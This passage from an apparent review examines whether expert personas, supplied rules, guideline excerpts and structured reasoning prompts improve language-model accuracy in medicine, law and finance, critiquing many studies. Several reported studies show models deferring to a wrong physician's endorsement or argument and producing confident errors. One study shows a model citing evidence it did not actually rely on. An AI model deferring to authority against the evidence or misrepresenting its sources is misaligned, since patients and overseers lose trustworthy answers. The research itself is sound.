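The matched persona did about as well as the average of all twelve personas, which included a professional writer and a roleplay storyteller, so most of the loss seems to come from having a persona at all. For two of the four subject groups, the matched persona was a helpful assistant rather than an expert. Qwen's entire loss came from those two groups, and its scores stayed the same in science and the humanities, where it played an expert.

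The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D for each MMLU question, instead of letting the models write out their answers. A persona could change those probabilities without affecting the answer the model would have written. Llama with the helpful-assistant persona scored 21.8% in social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something other than lost knowledge was involved.

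The results of Hu and colleagues are consistent with those of Basil and colleagues, because the gains from personas came on tasks that the Wharton tests did not cover. Neither group found a reliable benefit on hard questions with a known answer. The losses on MMLU may be this large only for small models scored in this way. For larger models, an expert label probably changes accuracy very little and sometimes lowers it.

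### An apparent exception in medicine

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, found much larger effects from a single sentence. They had five medical models decide whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with more routine complaints. Telling the models they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy on the emergency cases by around 20 percentage points, and calibration error fell by a similar amount. Accuracy on the routine cases fell by around 10 points.

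A lower threshold for choosing emergency care could explain both changes. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would get every true emergency right and every routine case wrong, without knowing any more medicine. The medical roles made the models choose emergency care up to 21 percentage points more often. They also raised the ratio of patients wrongly sent to emergency care to patients wrongly kept away from it. This shift may be worthwhile in a stroke unit, but a family doctor using the same prompt would send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

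Describing the physician as "cautious" or "bold" did not reliably control how often the models chose emergency care. HuatuoGPT-72B chose it for 72% of cases as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, while MedGemma-27B chose it less often as a cautious physician (85%) than as a bold one (87%).

Stating priorities explicitly can have clearer effects. In *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning*, Harada (2026) told GPT-5.2 Pro to act as an emergency clinician who was either busy or had time, and who put either safety or efficiency first. Four of the 28 invented cases contained a trap. In one, it was dangerous to recommend drugs against blood clots before ruling out a tear in the aorta. The busy, efficient clinician fell into the trap in all eight runs, while the other three versions avoided it in all 24. All four had the same profession, so the difference came from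 the instructions about time and priorities. Harada didn't test the model without a persona, so the experiment doesn't show whether the role itself helped.

### Effects on confidence

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that expert roles raise a model's confidence while accuracy stays about the same. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions. If an expert label raised a model's confidence in its own answers without changing their accuracy, confident errors would become more common.

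However, in this experiment the model predicted how well a certain kind of person would do, rather than judging its own answers. In one prompt, it answered ten multiple-choice questions in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, which described a person called "A" as, say, an expert in the subject, it estimated how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly.

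Suppose a model gets four questions right whether it plays an expert or a layman, but estimates that an expert would get eight right and a layman two. Xu and colleagues would call the first estimate overconfident and the second underconfident, because they compare both with the model's own score. But real experts probably would do better than laymen, so the model's only mistake may be expecting someone called an expert to know more than it does when it plays one.

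Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the question. The researchers told the models that they were people of a certain race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores, and their estimates varied between groups although their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied less. A role can therefore change a model's estimate of its own performance, but these roles did not mention expertise. A direct test would collect a confidence figure with each answer, with and without an expert label, and compare both AUROC and average confidence.

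### The case for keeping role labels

People also use roles to set the tone, audience and scope of an answer. Meincke still considers personas "immensely useful" for this. Developers' advice has also moved toward this use. An apparently older Anthropic page listed "enhanced accuracy" as a reason to use roles, especially in complex legal and financial work. Anthropic's newer *Prompting best practices* recommends a role to focus Claude's "behavior and tone". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 puts role definitions back at the top of the prompt, but also advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that does the job.

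*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how roles affect longer answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on a five-point scale. One kind of role, the generic label, was a short sentence such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". Another, the selected role, was a fuller description that a search system and a second model picked for each question.

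| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Generic label | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Selected role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The generic label made answers seem more expert and less clear, but no more accurate, as one would expect if labels mainly change style. The gain in depth is uncertain, because model judges may score professional wording higher. The selected roles had higher overall scores than no role in medicine and psychology, where many questions were requests for advice, but lower scores in law, finance, science and technology.

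Answers with the fuller roles were also longer and often contained extra caveats. Like prompt D, the caveats could reduce the number of confident errors without changing any answers, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether they appeared mostly in wrong answers.

A role can also limit which questions a model answers, but the refusals in the Wharton experiment show that the limit can be a disadvantage. For example, a model told that it is a pharmacist may refuse a physiotherapy question that it could have answered. Someone who wants a certain tone or audience can ask for it directly, for instance with "write for a ward nurse", though these experiments did not compare such instructions with roles.

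They also did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. An expert label may help those models even less if they reason before answering, since reasoning already recovers much of the knowledge that a quick answer misses. But the label could affect their accuracy, abstention and confidence differently, so a hospital would have to test all three on the model it uses.

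## Supplying facts and rules from the field

A model given only a role label must recall the relevant knowledge from its training. Supplying a fact, such as the clarithromycin rule, puts that knowledge in the prompt, but the model still has to do three things with it.

A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the right rule. It must first recognize that the rule is relevant, which is easy if the prompt contains five rules and the notes name both drugs, but harder if the prompt contains a hospital's whole drug list and the notes give only a brand name. If the rule contradicts what the model learned in training, the model must then follow the rule. Finally, it must apply the rule correctly to the patient. For example, a rule that halves a dose below a certain level of kidney function helps only if the model finds the latest kidney result, compares it with the threshold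 and calculates the new dose.

How much a fact can help depends on how well the model would have done without it. Suppose 97% of the facts in a prompt are right and the model always follows them. It will then be right on 97% of the questions that those facts settle. If it would have got 30% of these questions right without the prompt, the prompt adds 67 percentage points. If it would have got 96% right, the prompt adds one point, and if it would have got 99% right, the prompt lowers its accuracy by two points.

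The largest gains should come from facts the model lacks. Some are local, such as the antibiotic that one hospital uses first for sepsis. Some are recent, such as a drug warning that came out after the model's training ended. Others are unwritten workplace rules, such as phoning the consultant before stopping a blood thinner. Without these facts, the model is likely to give national or outdated advice, which sounds right and is hard to catch. Adding textbook facts helps less because strong models have already stored most of them. Stating such a fact may still help a model that fails to recall it, but letting the model reason before it answers often has the same effect without anyone having to write the fact down.

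### Expert context in hospital cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured what happens when a clinician's thinking goes into the prompt. They took 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and cut each one off before the doctors' discussion. Eight models, in 21 versions that differed mainly in how much they reasoned, had to list three to seven possible diagnoses and recommend next steps. Each version answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

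- The model saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and suitable next steps.
- It saw the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

In the second and third conditions, the prompt told the model to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. The table shows how often the right diagnosis appeared in the model's list, compared with the first condition.

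| | Expert context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |
| Smallest change | +9.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) | +0.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) |
| Largest change | +44.2 (Qwen3-80B Instruct) | −29.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Versions with a statistically significant change | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The gain of 20.4 points overstates how much the expert context improved the models' reasoning, because the right diagnosis was on the expert's list. Suppose the list has five entries and a model misses the diagnosis in 25 of 100 cases. If the model adds three of the entries to its answer at random, it will include the right one in 15 of those 25 cases on average, gaining 15 points without any medical reasoning.

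The models repeated much of what they were given. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and for next steps it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lists that practising clinicians had written for an earlier study had a similar effect on GPT-4o. A doctor who supplies a list may take the model's answer for a second opinion when part of it is her own list. Lopez and colleagues say their design can't separate repetition from better reasoning. All 21 versions also put the right diagnosis first more often. That takes more than adding the expert's entries to an answer, but a short list that contains the right diagnosis also makes it easier to pick.

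The misleading context was a fairly mild test. It left out the right diagnosis but did not argue for a wrong one, so a model that knew the answer could add it. The bad next steps show the effect of wrong advice more clearly. Clinicians rated 246 of them by how much harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning.

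Across all versions, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. Running a case many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs would therefore remove most of the dangerous ones. This filter kept about 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

Some models lost less accuracy to the misleading context when they reasoned more. Without reasoning, GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and in 65.1% after the misleading context. At higher reasoning settings, it did better on its own, reaching up to 82.5%, and lost only 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points. Qwen3-80B lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no clear trend as reasoning increased, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either of its settings.

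Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. The researchers tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. All three recovered what they had lost to the misleading context and kept the gain from the expert context. Claude scored 70.5% on its own and 67.3% with the misleading context, which rose to 73.0% when the statement was added. Describing the clinician as inexperienced had a similar effect on how often the right diagnosis appeared.

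With these warnings, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The warnings worked less well for potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one, depending on the warning.

This result also bears on whether the models merely repeat what the expert tells them. If they had gained from the expert's list only by deferring to it, a warning that the list might be unreliable should have reduced the gain. It did not, which suggests that they judged the entries at least partly on their merits, although adding one more diagnosis to a list has little downside. A pharmacist writing a prompt could likewise mark which of her rules are settled and which are only her working habits.

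### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Lopez and colleagues also tested open disagreement. They had each model choose a single diagnosis from its list. A clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
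| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o accepted the clinician's argument almost every time, so its agreement is very weak evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rejected most bad arguments but also most good ones. The d′ calculated from these figures is about 1.2 for GPT-5 without reasoning and about 0.9 with the most reasoning. Reasoning seems to have made GPT-5 harder to persuade without making it better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different cases, and the cases that a model first got wrong are probably harder.

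Such a model might also resist a house rule that is valid but unusual. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because its arguments came after the model had answered, whereas a house rule would come at the start of the prompt.

Giving reasons doesn't always make a claim more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a clinician's wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative. Whether to explain each rule in a prompt may therefore depend on the model.

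The apparent rank of the source also matters. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line in which a person of a certain rank endorsed an answer without giving reasons. In medicine, the four ranks ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% of them correctly.

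| Who endorsed a wrong answer | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | −0.261 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, so lower entropy means more confidence. Wrong endorsements from the three lower ranks made the model slightly less accurate and less confident. The physician's wrong endorsement cut its accuracy to 18.7% and made it more confident, so the prompt produced confident errors. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points. The model gave weight to the physician's rank in both cases, and the line contained no other basis for judging the answer.

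Many of the models, but not all, lost more accuracy as the endorser's rank rose. On the same exam, a first-year student's wrong endorsement raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B by 18.1 points. Trust does not easily explain this gain, and the scoring may be responsible. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters and did not let the models write anything first. Two of the four reasoning models scored only 26% and 28% without an endorsement, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers concluded that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they tested those models without letting them reason. The results from GPT-5 and Qwen3 suggest that reasoning can help. The models that Mammen and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

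In a further experiment, the researchers compared the models' internal activity on correct answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style, with no author named. When they subtracted the difference from the models' activity, the models became less likely to follow the physician's wrong endorsements. An expert's title and writing style may therefore affect a model in related ways. If so, a wrong rule written in fluent professional language could mislead a model even without a title.

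A model can also appear to use the supplied evidence while answering from memory. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up and cite medical evidence. When they rewarded it only for right answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that were uncited or unsupported by the cited evidence rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they replaced the evidence with irrelevant text, this model's accuracy fell by only 5 points, so it had mostly not needed the evidence. A second version, which was rewarded for a right answer only if the cited evidence supported its claims, lost 17 points.

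The second version was about as accurate with the real evidence (75.1%), and only 4.7% of its claims lacked support. The difference in training would matter most where a local rule differs from common practice, because a model that answers from memory would give the common practice and might still cite the local rule. Someone therefore has to check both that the answer cites the right rule and that its conclusion follows from that rule.

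### Guideline text in the prompt

Many organisations already have written rules, so they can put the relevant passages into the prompt. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for 300 guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The system splits the guidelines into about 10,000 passages, finds the ten most relevant to a question, and gives them to the model with an instruction to use only those passages.

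The researchers tested it on 70 questions and used another model to score faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the source text supports.

| Model | From memory | With guideline passages |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |

With the passages, the three models scored almost the same, so the one that had scored lowest from memory gained the most. Training on guidelines was a poor substitute for having the text at hand. Meditron3-8B, a small medical model trained partly on guidelines such as NICE's, scored 43.0% from memory. Searching the NICE website raised Claude's score to 88.3%, still well below its score with the passages.

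These figures exaggerate the fall in errors, because they count true claims as errors if the guideline doesn't contain them, and a model that answers from memory will make some of these. Seven clinicians also rated the answers, but only those from models with the passages, so their ratings don't show how much the passages helped. On average they judged GPT-4.1 98.7% accurate and o4-mini 96.6%, and they found no answer completely wrong. The average clinician rated one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers as unsafe, and three of o4-mini's.

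Most of the unsafe answers left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal these omissions, because an answer that gives three of five criteria contains only supported claims. Such an answer looks complete to a user and comes with a source, so it can be a confident error even if every sentence in it is true.

One way to prevent invented details is to stop the model from rewriting the guideline. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of each guideline and had the model reply only with the numbers of the lines that answered the question. A program then printed those lines. The model could choose the wrong lines, but it couldn't change a dose or make up a warning.

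The researchers compared this with a method that asks the model for the smallest safe set of sentences, each with a label such as "safety critical". Three of the paper's authors, all clinicians, rated the answers to 96 questions about short hospital guidelines.

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
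| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Asking for the smallest safe set gave answers less than half as long, but one in six had a major omission. Choosing line numbers included text the user didn't need more often, which is usually less dangerous than a major omission. All the methods in the study selected guideline text, so the study doesn't show how many errors free rewriting would have added.

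The relevant rule is harder to find in a longer document. On NICE guidelines, which averaged about 5,200 words, three models that chose line numbers recovered 85% to 94% of the medical terms in the reference answers. A second method, in which the model first drafts an answer from memory and then picks guideline sentences that support or correct it, recovered 95% to 97%. A draft from memory can therefore help a model find the right passage, although a wrong draft could presumably lead it to the wrong one.

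### Outdated and misapplied rules

Lewis and colleagues warn that their system would repeat any error in a guideline. It would also repeat a rule that has become outdated since it was copied. Their copy of the guidelines dates from 16 July 2025, so unless someone updated it, it would lack any changes NICE has made since then. They did not test how the models handle outdated rules, but their prompt could make the problem worse because it forbids the models to use anything outside the supplied passages. A model that had learned of newer advice in training would have to leave it out.

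That instruction makes more sense for local protocols, where the model's training is usually the weaker source, than for fields that change quickly and that its training covers well. A pharmacist could instead date each rule and tell the model to follow it but report any conflict with its training. Lewis and colleagues did not test this either, and users would soon stop paying attention to a model that often raises false alarms.

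A model can misapply even a current rule if it misreads the rule's scope. One NICE guideline uses two bullet points to recommend certain thyroid tests for adults with a suspected pituitary problem and for children. A sentence below the bullet points adds a further test for both groups if the first result is low. The model that graded faithfulness took this sentence to apply only to children and marked down a correct answer about adults. Lewis and colleagues attribute the error to the indentation. A model answering a clinician's question could make the same mistake, so writing "for adults and children" in the rule itself is safer than relying on the layout.

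Real cases also tend to involve several rules at once, whereas each of the 70 questions drew on a single guideline. An elderly patient with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease falls under at least three guidelines, which may recommend different drugs. The prompt then needs to include which rule takes priority.

### Rules that nobody has written down

Experts can't paste a guideline into a prompt if their rules exist only in their heads. Asking them to write the rules down often doesn't work, because people find it easier to judge a case than to explain how they judge cases in general. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2026), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, propose working out the rules from an expert's judgments of carefully chosen cases.

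The paper's main example is a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant. A language model helps the team list the relevant factors and group them under seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the project fits the call and whether it is financially viable. These questions have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of answers, too many to ask about one by one.

The method cuts this number by assuming that a better answer to any question never makes the overall decision worse. If the expert would apply in one situation, she would also apply in any situation that is at least as good on every question. If she would not apply, she would also not apply in any situation that is no better on any question. In the worked example, the expert rejects a project that does well on everything except its fit with the call, which settles all 64 combinations with a poor fit. After four judgments, the method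 has classified 83 of the 128 combinations.

The assumption doesn't suit every factor. A patient's potassium level, for example, can be too low or too high, so a higher level is not always better. An expert would have to rephrase the question as "Is the potassium level within the normal range?" Writing good questions is therefore a large part of the work.

The same exercise shows that a language model can't supply a team's own rules for making a decision. When Kovalerchuk and Fegley asked Perplexity, an AI search service, how to combine the answers, it returned generic formulas, such as saying yes if most of the answers are yes. Those formulas couldn't account for the fact that this team would never apply for a grant that doesn't fit its work.

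To show how much harm a wrong guess could do, the researchers invented three decision rules (strict, moderate and lenient) based on 20 yes-or-no questions. If the team uses the lenient rule and the model guesses the moderate one, the two rules disagree on only 0.76% of all possible combinations of answers, because both reject nearly every combination. But the model would reject 97.3% of the projects the team would apply for. This example illustrates what could happen, and the researchers did not measure how often a model makes such a guess.

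The best evidence that the questioning itself works comes from earlier studies of breast X-rays, which did not involve language models. A radiologist's rules for two decisions, whether to order a biopsy and whether to suspect cancer, covered 11 yes-or-no features. Working out both sets of rules took fewer than 40 questions, instead of 4,096, and less than an hour. But the rules matched the radiologist's own diagnoses in only 18 of 30 test cases. The other 12 depended on features outside the 11. Rules that cover every combination of the listed features can therefore still leave out something the expert uses, and nothing in them would prompt a language model to express doubt.

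Kovalerchuk and Fegley did not test whether putting an expert's rules into a prompt reduces a model's errors. They propose a controlled study in which reviewers would judge real grant proposals and the researchers would compare a model working alone with one guided by the expert's rules.

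## Prescribing an expert's order of reasoning

Experts also know what to work out first. A pharmacist lists every medicine a patient takes before she checks any pair for interactions, because she might miss one if she reached a verdict earlier. A reasoning path puts that order into the prompt.

The idea grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the original 2022 version, people wrote worked examples for each kind of task. Other researchers soon found that adding only "Let's think step by step" also raised scores, though often by less than examples written for the task, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

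Steps that come before the answer can help because a language model builds on the words it has already produced. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B how much water a mixture of two fruit drinks contained. The model began with "16 liters", worked out the correct total of 15, and then kept calculating until it got 16 again. If it had done the sum first, it would not have had an earlier wrong answer to return to.

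The prompt "Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model, whereas a reasoning path fixes them. The best-known path in law is issue, rule, application, conclusion. As *L-MAD* (2026) describes it, the model identifies the legal question, finds the governing rule, applies it to the facts, and only then gives a verdict. Suppose a shop in England displays a coat in its window for £50 but refuses to sell it at that price.

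- **Issue:** Was the price in the window an offer that a customer could accept?
- **Rule:** Goods in a shop window are normally only an invitation to customers to make an offer.
- **Application:** The customer offered £50, and the shop declined.
- **Conclusion:** There is no contract, so the shop doesn't have to sell.

A model that isn't given the path might start from what seems fair and then look for a reason. The path requires the model to state a rule before the verdict, and a lawyer can check that rule. But the path doesn't supply the rule, so a model that doesn't know it can still get the second step wrong.

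Suppose a bond has a duration of 6 and its yield rises by 50 basis points. An analyst would first convert the units (50 basis points is 0.5 percentage points), then choose the formula (the price changes by about minus the duration times the change in yield), calculate the result (−6 × 0.5 = −3%), and check the sign (prices fall when yields rise). A model that skipped the conversion and treated 50 basis points as 5 percentage points would answer −30%.

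### Expert diagrams for finance exams

In *FinCoT*, Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such paths help. They used 1,032 multiple-choice questions like those in the exams for Chartered Financial Analysts (CFAs). Nine open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every question under four prompts:

- The question alone.
- The question with a general request to reason step by step.
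- A structured version, with tags that separate the reasoning from the final answer.
- The same tags plus nine diagrams, written as text, of the steps an expert would take in fields such as derivatives and financial reporting.

An AI research tool gathered the material for the diagrams, people with financial training checked it, and experienced CFAs reviewed the results. Each diagram took about two hours of expert work.

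| Model | Question alone | Step by step | Tags | Tags and expert diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
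| Fin-R1 (finance model) | 65.7% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| DianJin-R1 (finance model) | 78.4% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Fin-o1 (finance model) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.2% |
| Average | 69.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% |

In the paper's headline result, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 63.2% to 80.5%. Tags without any expert content raised its score to 78.5%, so the diagrams added only 2 of the 17 points. Even those 2 points may not be due to the diagrams, because the prompt that contained them also included instructions to reflect, verify the answer, restate the question and name its field.

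On average, the general request to reason step by step added 6.8 points. The diagrams added an average of 0.3 points over the tags alone, helping four models and hurting five. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than 8 points. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with the diagrams than with the bare question.

The largest gain over tags, 11 points for DianJin-R1, mostly recovered accuracy that the model had lost with the tags. It had scored 78.4% with the question alone. Answer length may partly explain this. DianJin-R1's answers averaged 7,200 tokens with the tags and 1,600 with all nine diagrams. When the researchers gave it only the economics diagram, its answers averaged 12,650 tokens, not far below the limit of 16,384, and its accuracy fell to 55.5%. Some of the wrong answers may therefore be unfinished, which would make them errors but not confidently wrong answers.

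The diagrams also contain less finance than one might expect. The one for bonds starts with the purpose of the investment, then covers economic conditions, the bond's features, risk and yield, recommendations, and a review of performance. A fund manager might follow these steps over several months. The diagram mentions duration but gives no formula, and the final review can't help with an exam question.

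### Diagrams from the wrong field

Nitarach and colleagues also put a single diagram in the prompt for questions from every field, so a model given the bond diagram had it even when answering questions about economics, accounting or ethics. For most questions, the diagram had the right format but described the wrong kind of work, which makes it an unplanned placebo prompt.

Qwen3-8B-Base scored between 78.9% and 80.7%, whichever of the nine diagrams it was given. A diagram could still help with questions in its own field without changing the overall score much. If a field makes up a tenth of the questions and its diagram raises accuracy on them by 10 points, the overall score rises by only 1 point.

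The comparison with the full set of diagrams is more informative, because the full set included the right diagram for every field except ethics. If the right diagram added 10 points, the full set should have scored roughly 9 points higher than each single diagram. It scored 80.5%, slightly less than the portfolio management diagram did alone.

For these small models, the gains seem to come mainly from being made to reason before answering, and very little from the financial content of the steps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.0% with all nine diagrams and 67.5% to 69.3% with one, so the eight irrelevant diagrams may have offset some benefit of the full set. But the model scored higher still with only the tags and no diagram.

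### Worked examples in medicine

A prompt can also demonstrate the reasoning instead of prescribing it. MedPrompt, a method from 2023, shows the model worked examples that resemble the question, has it reason step by step, and combines its answers to several versions of the question, each with the answer options in a different order. MedPrompt had consistently improved scores on medical knowledge exams, and *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested whether it also helps with the decisions a doctor makes during a case.

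The researchers took 36 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its reasoning turned off) chose from lists of possible diagnoses, immediate steps, tests and treatments. All three models were already almost perfect at the final diagnosis, so the researchers did not try to improve their performance on it.

MedPrompt helped most with choosing tests, the models' weakest task. GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and the method tended to make treatment choices worse too. Few of the differences were statistically significant. Only 21 cases included a question about tests, and the researchers set aside about 30% of those to use as examples.

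The score for each case was the share of the correct options that the model chose. A model can raise this score by ticking more boxes, even if many of the extra ones are wrong, so the gain in choosing tests could partly reflect a greater readiness to order them. (Chai and Zomorrodi report separately how many of the chosen options were correct.)

The researchers also tried replacing the similar examples with random ones. The similar examples did not consistently do better, even though a case of chest pain should be a better guide to another case of chest pain than a case of back pain. The relevance of the added material also mattered less than one would expect with the finance diagrams.

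The models wrote the explanations in the examples, so this did not test clinicians' reasoning. Chai and Zomorrodi first told each model to think step by step about the cases, then used its explanations of the ones it got right as examples. If there were too few, they gave the model the correct answer and had it write an explanation to fit. Cases the model got wrong went into the test set. This may have made MedPrompt look worse than it is, because the test set contained more cases on which step-by-step reasoning had already failed.

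### Legal exam questions

Issue-rule-application prompts are increasingly common in research on legal language models, according to *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026). In *LEGO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such a prompt with a general request to think step by step and with a much more detailed expert prompt. They tested Qwen3-8B on 723 civil law questions from China's national judicial exam. A question can have several correct options, and an answer counted as right only if it contained all of them and no others.

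The researchers also varied which statutes the model saw: none, those found by a simple search, those found by a search that used a map of the Civil Code drawn up by legal experts, or exactly the articles the official answer cites.

| Statutes in the prompt | Share of cited articles found | No reasoning instructions | Step by step | Issue, rule, application | Detailed expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
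| None | n/a | 25.5% | 29.2% | 31.1% | not tested |
| Simple search | 28% | 28.9% | 34.3% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Expert map | 73% | 30.3% | 35.6% | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| The cited articles | 100% | 31.1% | 34.7% | 37.9% | 41.2% |

The detailed prompt had the model write out the relevant provisions and how they relate to each other, then the facts, and then a judgment on each option. It added eleven instructions that legal experts had refined by studying the model's errors. One was not to confuse the validity of a contract with the transfer of ownership. Another explained that a clause saying a contract "shall not be held invalid solely because" of something is not a reason to hold it invalid.

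The detailed prompt beat "step by step" by 1.5 points with the simple search, 5.0 with the expert map and 6.5 with the cited articles. This makes sense, because good instructions for applying a rule help little if the prompt contains the wrong rule. With the simple search, the issue-rule-application prompt did worse than "step by step".

This is better evidence than FinCoT that expert content in a reasoning path can help. The gain seems to come less from the order of the steps than from the experts' instructions for carrying them out. But some of these instructions are closer to exam technique than to law, such as not choosing too many options and noticing when a question asks for the incorrect statements. If the experts refined the instructions on similar exam questions, part of the gain might not carry over to a client's problem. Chen and colleagues also did not test a prompt with eleven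 irrelevant instructions of the same length.

The researchers also calculated F1, which gives partial credit for choosing some of the correct options. Without statutes, the "step by step" instruction raised the share of perfect answers but lowered F1 from 0.54 to 0.47, because the remaining responses were on average further off or gave no usable answer. With the cited articles, the detailed prompt improved both measures compared with no reasoning instructions, raising F1 from 0.55 to 0.59.

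Larger models seem to gain less from a prescribed order. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing*, Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) gave models 258 yes-or-no questions from the Japanese bar exam, along with the relevant articles of law. Qwen3-235B scored 84.1% with a five-step prompt about requirements, exceptions, negations and quantifiers, and 84.5%, one more correct answer, with a prompt that used the order issue, rule, application, conclusion. Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.2% when asked only for the verdict and 80.6%, again one more correct answer, with a strict six-step prompt.

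The paper also reports that scores on another set of bar exam questions rose from 79.3% to 91.5% after the researchers switched to an issue-rule-application prompt. But they changed the model at the same time, so the increase is weak evidence that the prompt helped.

In the same paper, a much simpler prompt change improved results on a task in Canadian case law. The models had to find the paragraphs that support a court's decision, and the original prompt let them choose only one. Allowing several raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.56, because 95% of the test cases had more than one correct paragraph. Prescribing a careful order of reasoning could not have fixed this, because the models would still have been limited to one paragraph.

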